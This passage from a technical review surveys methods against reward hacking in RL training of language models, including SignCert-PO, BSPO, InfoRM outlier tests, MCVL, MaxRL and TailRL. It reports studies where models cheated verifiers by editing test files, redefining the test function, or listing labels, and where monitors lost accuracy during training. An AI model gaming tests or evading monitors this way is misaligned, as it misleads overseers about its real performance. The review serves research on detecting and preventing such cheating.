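For each batch, SignCert-PO sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses has a radius smaller than $\epsilon$. In the main runs with Pythia 1B, a small language model, that share was 40%, so the method reversed two in every five updates. This is a much stronger intervention than "reducing the weight of unreliable responses" might suggest.

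### Large advantages earn more trust

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and two responses in a larger group have advantages of 1 and 3. The table shows their weights when the higher-scoring response has much more unusual features than the other, and what would change if its features were equally ordinary.

| Response | Advantage | Feature distance | Radius | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
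| Lower-scoring | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.2 |
| Higher-scoring, unusual features | 3 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −1.0 |
| Higher-scoring, ordinary features | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.73 | +2.2 |

When two responses have the same feature distance, the one with the larger advantage gets more weight. Its advantage is three times the other's before weighting and 11 times after, so the weighting here does the opposite of suppressing high advantages.

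Unusual features reduce a response's weight only if they add little to its score. Doubling a response's difference from the group average doubles both its advantage and its feature distance, so the radius stays the same. The radius depends on the direction of the difference: it is largest when the response differs from the group in exactly the direction that $w$ rewards, and small when most of the difference lies in directions that barely affect the score.

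In the example of the eight responses to one prompt, suppose the seven honest responses have nearly identical features and the exploit's features are 96 units away. The group average is then 12 units from the honest responses and 84 from the exploit.

| Response | Advantage | Radius | Weighted advantage, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Weighted advantage, $\epsilon = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst honest | −1.5 | 0.125 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
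| Best honest | −0.9 | 0.075 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Exploit | +8.4 | 0.100 | +4.2 | −4.2 |

With the larger $\epsilon$, every update in the group reverses, so training discourages the exploit and encourages the honest responses, the best one most strongly. With the smaller $\epsilon$, the exploit still gets the strongest push upward. Since the rest of the batch determines $\epsilon$, the same exploit could be discouraged in one batch and encouraged in another. If the exploit had reached its score of 10 by moving straight along the direction that $w$ rewards, its radius would be the largest possible. This might happen with a reward model that had wrongly learned to treat length as quality.

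Ono and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem of eight actions, two of which are exploits with the highest proxy advantages. Ordinary training converged on the exploits, while SignCert-PO avoided them and reached the highest true reward. But this setup favors the method, because the exploits differ from the other actions in directions that the reward model weights less.

In training runs with language models, feature distance mattered less than the size of the advantage. Feature distance varied little between responses, and the responses with the lowest weights were mostly those that scored close to their group's average. Pythia 1B reached a win rate of 21.0% with ordinary training, 54.3% when Ono and colleagues weighted responses by the size of the advantage alone, and 60.0% with the full method. Most of the gain came from a rule that gives the largest advantages more relative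 influence. This suggests that many small, unreliable differences in score did more harm in these runs than a few very high scores.

### Results for SignCert-PO

The experiments followed the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. Each proxy reward model was the same size as the policy, except that the ensemble combined three smaller ones. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to a reference response after training. In the table, ordinary training is Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty, and the ensemble subtracts a penalty for disagreement among its reward models.

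| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
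| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both models worse than before, while SignCert-PO improved the smaller one by 11 points. Its lead was widest for Pythia 1B, whose reward model lost accuracy fastest as the policy changed. Gemma 3, a judge from an unrelated model family, ranked the Pythia 1B policies in the same order. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where SignCert-PO was no better than ordinary training and BSPO beat it by 12 points.

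Ideal early stopping would shrink SignCert-PO's 39-point lead on Pythia 1B to about 6 points, since the ordinary run reached 55.8% at its best point during training, against 62.1% for SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's final gold score was still higher than the ordinary run's peak, at a much lower KL divergence, and none of the stronger KL penalties that Ono and colleagues tried brought ordinary training to the same peak. The method seems to have modestly improved the tradeoff between gold score and KL divergence, as well as preventing a large decline.

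SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training.

Choosing the share of updates to reverse is a harder problem for developers. Ono and colleagues picked each method's settings using the gold model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, which aren't available in ordinary training. For Pythia 1B, reversing 10% of updates gave a win rate of 20%, no better than ordinary training, while reversing 40% gave a win rate of 60% and reversing 50% gave 53%. But for Qwen 1.5B on the same task, going from 10% to 50% lowered the win rate from 66% to 54%. When the Pythia reward model had trained on 20 times as much data and had begun to overfit, ordinary training beat every setting of SignCert-PO.

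Correcting the reward model directly worked almost as well. Retraining it after every 100,000 samples, to keep it accurate as the policy changed, raised the result of ordinary training on Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining this retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. SignCert-PO by itself does not change the reward model, uses numbers the model has already computed, and adds almost no training time.

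Like AdvPO, SignCert-PO can miss errors in the features themselves. Ono and colleagues partly checked this by adding random noise to the whole reward model, and responses with a larger radius kept their signs more often (a rank correlation of 0.72). This is a mild test, because a systematic error in the features would remain after the noise is added. They also acknowledge that SignCert-PO targets errors in sign, although one greatly inflated score can shift the group's average and flip the signs of accurate scores, as in the eight-response example.

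### Tokens the reward model has seen

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* introduces BSPO, which performed best on Qwen 1.5B. BSPO treats a response's score as reliable if every token in the response could plausibly have appeared at that point in the reward model's training data. To estimate this, the researchers keep the reward model's original ability to predict the next token, and train the model on the preference data to do both prediction and scoring. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is zero, or in practice below a tiny threshold.

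BSPO then changes the targets for PPO's value function. If $\beta(a|s)$ is the predicted probability of token $a$ after the text $s$, the value of the token becomes

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \beta(a|s) > 0 \\ \text{the lowest possible value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsupported token gets the lowest value even if the reward model would give the finished response a very high score. This doesn't affect policies that write only supported tokens, and the paper proves that training with exact values converges to the best such policy.

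The test picks out unreliable scores. The researchers paired responses from training with responses from the initial policy and compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they weren't, where guessing would give 50%. During ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as the gold score began to fall.

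In the paper's experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of three sizes, BSPO reached higher gold scores than a KL penalty or an ensemble did. It also beat a method that keeps the proxy reward below a threshold, set at the point where overoptimization began in earlier runs. That method kept the proxy reward near the threshold as intended, but quality, as measured by the gold score, kept changing.

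Ono and colleagues' results for BSPO are much less consistent. On summaries, it fell well short of ordinary training with both larger models. On AlpacaFarm, it did worse than no reinforcement learning with both the larger and the smaller model. BSPO may be somewhat better than it looks in the table, because the researchers had to write their own implementation and most of these figures come from single runs.

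BSPO's design has other limits. It can miss an exploit made entirely of familiar tokens, like the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated. According to the paper, BSPO also can't fix a reward model that learned the wrong preferences from its own data, and an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

### Responses with unusual features

A response can also be unusual as a whole, even if each token is ordinary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, whose penalty on unusual features came up earlier, uses this idea in a statistical test for reward hacking. The test relies on a reward model called InfoRM, which encodes each response as a short list of numbers, adds random noise, and predicts people's preferences from the result. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the information about the response that the noisy numbers retain,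 so InfoRM tends to drop details that don't help predict preferences.

The researchers collect these encodings for responses from the initial policy and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a new response with encoding $s$, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose there are only two numbers, and the initial policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A response that is 2 from the mean in the first has a $D^2$ of 4, while a response that is 0.5 from the mean in the second has a $D^2$ of 25, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

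If the encodings are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a value at least that high. A response counts as an outlier if this probability is below 1%. For encodings of two numbers, the cutoff is a $D^2$ of about 9.2, so only the second response would be an outlier. The paper looks for reward hacking by tracking the share of outliers among the policy's responses, which it calls the Mahalanobis outlier probability. About 1% is normal, and a sharp rise suggests that hacking has started.

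In runs with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. The responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the rest, and ordinary distance and the angle between encodings separated them less clearly. This signal could in principle be used to distinguish an exploit from an equally high-scoring answer that resembles the initial policy's responses, which the score alone cannot do.

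The results below show what the distance penalty adds when the reward model is already InfoRM. They give the share of comparisons that a Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty won and lost, as judged by GPT-4. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |

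On helpfulness, the distance penalty had little effect, while the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement. On harmlessness, InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking late in training. Both penalties helped, and the distance penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty.

The test failed with standard reward models, whose outliers were more scattered and included many normal responses. A developer therefore can't add the alarm to an existing reward model without retraining it. The evidence also depends heavily on GPT-4, which checked responses for known symptoms of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevant answers. Any exploit that GPT-4 missed would have counted as a normal response. A policy that learned to do something new and good could also set off the alarm, because the test always compares its responses with those of the initial policy.

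### Asking what an experience would teach

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, judge a reward by where learning from it would lead. Their method, MCVL, applies to agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. An experience here is one step: a situation, an action, the reward, and the situation that followed. Before storing a new one, the agent goes through this check:

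1. Predict the reward with a learned reward model. If the prediction is close to the actual reward, store the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. Run both copies and score their behavior with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the check.
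4. Store the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

When a reward is surprising, MCVL trains a copy of the agent on the experience and rejects the experience if the copy scores badly by the agent's existing standards. In one test, the agent should push a box upward, but a button at the bottom of the grid gives an undeserved 5 points. An ordinary agent presses the button repeatedly while pushing the box down. The copy that learned from the button did the same and scored badly, so MCVL rejected the experience. In another version, the 5 points came from a cell at the top, where collecting them didn't interfere with the task. MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy. Discarding all surprising rewards did worse in the original test because it also threw away useful information.

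The guarantee depends on how accurately the agent estimates a policy's true return. If every estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can leave the agent at most $2\epsilon$ worse off than ignoring it, since each of the two scores being compared can be wrong by $\epsilon$. MCVL also never rejects an experience that would have improved the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could in principle add up over many decisions.

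Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The reward flaws in the robot tasks included a hidden spot that gave 50 points if an arm stayed there for 15 frames. Ordinary agents exploited the flaws. In all seven tasks, MCVL did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

A simpler method did nearly as well, though. The researchers trained the reward model on exploit-free data, froze it, and let the agent learn from its predictions with no checks. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the sixth, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL succeeded there only because its check used a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes, so the comparison wasn't fair. The seventh task is therefore the only clean evidence for the check itself. In it, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor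 is present, and the agent with the frozen reward model failed badly.

MCVL fails when the agent's initial standards are wrong. It needs initial data without exploits, and without such data it did no better than an ordinary agent. Opryshko and colleagues say it wouldn't stop the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because the reward model would learn that hitting targets is valuable. MCVL is also weaker in unfamiliar situations. Detection became less consistent when the number of supervisors on the screen rose from one to ten, although the task stayed the same. Short test runs can also favor the exploit if honest behavior takes several low-reward steps before it reaches a high reward.

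The checks require a lot of computation. Each one took between 1,000 and 15,000 training updates, depending on the grid game, with half for each copy. Most experiences were accepted without a check, so training the robots took only 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. Those agents were tiny networks, and retraining two copies of a large language model for every surprising score would take far more computation.

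## Rare successes and pass-or-fail rewards

Reliability signals from a reward model can sometimes distinguish a breakthrough from an exploit with an equally high score. A program that computes a speedup or runs tests provides no such signals, so suppressing its highest scores risks losing discoveries along with exploits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere did the opposite and amplified rare high rewards, which in effect gave an estimate of the size of that loss.

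### Amplifying rare successes

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MaxRL, a method for pass-or-fail rewards. If $p$ is the chance that the policy solves a given prompt, ordinary training raises the average of $p$ over all prompts. MaxRL raises the average of $\log p$, as developers do when they train an image classifier on labeled pictures. Since

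$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

a prompt that the policy solves once in 100 tries gets 100 times as much weight as in ordinary training, and one it solves half the time gets twice as much.

The policy's real success rate is unknown, so MaxRL estimates it from the group. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the successful responses and divides by the number of responses, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes. In code, this means dividing each advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. The average weight then comes to about

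$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

which is close to $1/p$ if a group usually contains a success, and never exceeds $N$.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues extended this to graded rewards with Tail-Likelihood RL, or TailRL. Any threshold $\tau$ turns a graded reward into a pass-or-fail one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the chance of exceeding $\tau$, added up over all thresholds. TailRL adds up the logarithms of those chances instead:

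$$\int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

The responses that clear a threshold split one unit of credit equally, and each response's total credit is the sum of its shares from every threshold below its reward. In the example of the eight responses to one prompt, all eight clear the thresholds from 0 to 0.1, so each gets an eighth of the credit for that range. Only the exploit clears the thresholds from 0.7 to 10, so it gets all 9.3 units for that range.

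Under GRPO, the exploit's advantage is 1.7 times that of the best response in an ordinary group whose rewards run from 0.1 to 0.8. The ratio is 24 without GRPO's division and 48 under TailRL.

### What the amplification gained

The clearest gains came from a task much like the CUDA one. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and equal to the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's programs were both correct and faster than the original.

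GRPO and RLOO (a similar method that compares each response with the average of the others) ended up producing copies. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward ended just below 1. TailRL's programs failed more often, but their average reward was 2.92. On test problems, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the input with TailRL and 0.98 times as fast with GRPO. TailRL was still improving when training stopped, so these figures compare the methods after equal amounts of training, not their final results.

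The other experiments also favored amplification where successes were rare:

- In a maze task, TailRL learned from starting policies that found a shortest path once in 10,000 tries. GRPO and RLOO didn't learn reliably from such policies. When early successes were more common, the three methods did about equally well.
- In a task that required clicking on the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates on a single try. But TailRL needed only 8 tries (4 with a larger model) to match RLOO's success rate over 1,024.
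- On math problems, MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. Benefiting from this requires a checker that can pick out the correct one.

Learning speed didn't fully explain the difference between MaxRL and GRPO. In one experiment on grade-school math, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

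These figures are only indirect evidence of what suppression could lose, because none of the experiments tested a cap or a trim. The rewards were also hard to fake. The speedups, for example, came from a simulator that excluded timing noise. With a timer like KernelBench's original one, which didn't count work on extra streams, TailRL would probably have amplified fake speedups too.

### One success in sixteen

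Suppose one of 16 responses to a hard problem is correct. The table shows the advantage of a successful response under three schemes, for this group and for groups with more successes.

| Successes out of 16 | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | +3.87 | +15 |
| 4 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +3 |
| 8 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 15 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.07 |

GRPO already favors rare successes, and when only one of 16 responses succeeds, MaxRL gives it nearly four times the advantage that GRPO does. A defense that drops the top response removes that one success. The remaining 15 rewards are all zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

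Trimming does more damage on harder problems. If the policy solves a problem once in 16 tries on average, 64% of groups contain at least one success, but only 26% contain the two or more that a group needs to be useful after trimming. If the policy solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, trimming cuts the share of useful groups from 1.6% to 0.012%, so the policy would need over 130 times as many groups, on average, before it could learn anything about that problem. Trimming hardly affects easy problems, so a developer who looks only at average performance early in training might not notice the loss.

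The same applies if the lone success is an exploit. Trimming would then protect the policy, while MaxRL would give the exploit an advantage of 15.

### Cheating for the same reward

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs earns 1, the same as a correct program, so capping, trimming or robust averaging cannot tell them apart. With graded rewards, an exploit can at least sometimes stand out.

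Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found this kind of cheating in reasoning models. The models were asked to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained on automatically checked answers, including GPT-5, often listed each example's label instead. The checker accepted these lists because it only tested whether the output gave the right labels.

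*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how such cheating spreads during training. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They could edit both the file for their answer and the file containing the test. Passing the test earned a reward of 1, whether the model had solved the problem or tampered with the files. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original problem.

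Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its answers by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which was also what reinforcement learning rewarded, so the 1.2% that passed by cheating stayed in. With this fine-tuning first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat in 96% of its answers during reinforcement learning, almost always by making the test accept anything, and its true success rate fell as cheating spread.

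But flawed tests don't always do serious harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with about three tests each and another with roughly a hundred tests per problem. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined had real bugs. Even so, the two models' success rates on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was also the same at the end of training as at the start. These were mostly ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the tests, not a trick the model could learn and reuse, and the runs lasted only 400 steps.

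### Why the record of passes isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the limitation applies to any method whose only information is which responses passed. Suppose two kinds of programs pass the tests. In one possible world, the first kind is correct and the second cheats, and in another the roles are reversed. Both kinds pass in both worlds, so the training records are identical. An update that makes cheating rarer without reducing correct programs in the first world therefore makes correct programs rarer without reducing cheating in the second.

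This is a worst-case result because it assumes that any labeling of the passing programs is possible. Someone who sees a program replace the test with an empty function can label it correctly, but they know the label from understanding the task, not from the reward.

As in the multiplication experiment, wrong answers can become more common even when they earn the same reward as correct ones. To see when this happens, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, cheating and failing responses, and let $q$ be the share of passing responses that cheat. Moya and colleagues show that, under idealized training, $q$ grows exactly when

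$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of failing ones also pushes the policy toward cheating. The second is never negative, and it grows as cheating becomes more common. In the simplest policy, with one parameter for each kind of response, the condition reduces to $q > 1/2$, so the more common kind of passing response takes over.

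In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to some rules. The grader checked only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. Afterwards, 99.4% of its answers passed the grader, but only 2.2% were correct.

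To counter the cheating, Moya and colleagues audited passing answers for correctness. They computed the direction that would make the cheating answers they caught less likely, removed any part of it that would slow the rise in the pass rate, and added the rest to each update. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Partial audits probably worked so well partly because all the cheating took one simple form. A policy with many different exploits might require more auditing.

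### How accurate does a monitor have to be?

An experiment from December 2025 tested less reliable sources of extra information. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and gave it the name of the function that would test its code. The model could replace the real test by defining a function with the same name. At first it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers, but it learned the trick within about 100 steps in every run and eventually cheated in 79% of answers.

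The researchers compared three remedies, with three runs for each version. A penalty took away the reward for correctness whenever a monitor flagged an answer as cheating. Screening excluded flagged answers from the update. The third, inoculation prompting, used no monitor. The researchers added an instruction during training that encouraged or permitted cheating, then removed it afterward, hoping the model would cheat only when told to.

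With a perfect monitor, which compared each answer against the real tests, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. So the exploit can be removed without slowing learning if the monitor correctly identifies wrong answers.

Screening probably did slightly worse because it only ignores exploits. It left in answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test, so the model replaced the test more and more often. A penalty discourages the exploit, which is the same advantage that reversing an update has over trimming it.

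The imperfect monitors gave less predictable results:

- A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time still let one of the three penalty runs learn the exploit, and cheating averaged 15%.
- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training. Used with the penalty, it kept cheating at 0%. With screening, one run learned to cheat.
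- A language-model judge was right about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. It gave some protection as a penalty, while two of three runs with screening learned to cheat. Either way, it also flagged many honest answers, and the models learned much less about programming.

Monitor accuracy correlated with programming performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. The researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy and the amount of cheating, partly because most runs either avoided the exploit entirely or learned it thoroughly. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did, but it failed more often. Inoculation prompting gave inconsistent results, and the prompt that protected best also reduced performance most.

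The failure at 90% accuracy has a simple explanation. A correct answer earned 3 points, proper formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. An exploit therefore averaged

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

which is more than the 0.5 that an ordinary wrong answer earned. On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating still paid. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of exploits, the penalty has to exceed $3/c$, or about 3.3 in this case. A larger penalty also does more harm to honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

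Monitors can also become targets of reward hacking. In runs where the exploit spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the monitor was worse at recognizing exploits in long answers.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a gentler method that uses the model's internal activity. The method measures how strongly each response activates a direction associated with cheating and lowers the advantage of responses that score above average, so two programs that both earn a reward of 1 can have different advantages. Responses that score below average get no bonus, because a bonus would reward the policy for hiding the signal.

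### Adding criteria can concentrate the pressure

Developers can also get more information by replacing one pass-or-fail check with many, as in a rubric. It seems sensible to give more weight to checks that only some responses in a group pass, because the policy can learn only from those. A method called POW3R does this.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a small judge, then tested it on a different medical benchmark with a stronger judge. They averaged the results from steps 400 to 600, late in training. Overclaiming is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

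| Method | Best score | Late score | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| POW3R | 31.0% | 27.0% | 42.2% |
| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |

Reweighting did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. The evidence is modest, since each result comes from one run and they used a simplified version of POW3R that reacts immediately to each group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a separate comparison in which POW3R scored about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO. Still, favoring informative criteria doesn't reliably protect against exploits, and it can apparently encourage them.

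Their own method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random part of the rubric at each step, and it ignores the same part for every response in a group. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and training drops five. A response that leads the group on only one criterion loses its lead half the time, while a response that leads on six always keeps some of its lead. On average, dropout only rescales the advantages before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, so any benefit comes from making rewards for narrow tricks less dependable.

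The best scores are almost the same for all three methods, so stopping the ordinary run early would have worked nearly as well on these questions. But when Yang and colleagues compared runs at 40% overclaiming, dropout scored 31.3% and the ordinary rubric scored 28.5%. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to describe a good answer.

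### Which jumps are implausible?

Defenders of suppression can reply that it can be limited to scores that no honest response could plausibly reach. This would spare most discoveries, but it requires a reference level, an estimate of how well an honest response could do on the same prompt.

Physical limits sometimes set a ceiling on legitimate performance. If a program has to read a gigabyte of data and the chip can read two terabytes per second, the program needs at least half a millisecond. A shorter reported time means something is wrong with the measurement. An algorithm that avoids unnecessary calculations can still earn its full reward, as long as it reads the data.

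With pass-or-fail rewards, a single reward of 1 is never implausible, so the reference level has to be a pass rate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for its tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so the pass rate without cheating is zero and every pass is a sign of cheating. Developers could mix such tasks into training to detect cheating, though a model might learn to recognize them.

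On ordinary tasks, estimating the honest pass rate requires a better check on a sample of responses. Zhang did something similar before training, sampling 16 solutions per problem from the initial model and running the larger set of tests on those that passed the original tests. The results predicted fairly well which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Such an estimate also goes out of date. Suppose an honest model passes a task once in 16 tries. If 8 of 16 responses suddenly pass, the odds of that happening by chance are about two in a million. That is rare enough to trigger an alarm, but a model that had honestly learned to solve the task half the time would trigger it too. Updating the reference from the policy's own pass rate would avoid that false alarm, but the reference would then rise with the exploit, just as the running clip's window rises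 with the policy's scores. The reference has to come from something the policy can't influence, such as hidden tests or audits.

Even an accurate reference level misses exploits whose rewards stay within the plausible range. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment raised the training reward by 8.4 points, which a developer could easily have mistaken for ordinary progress.
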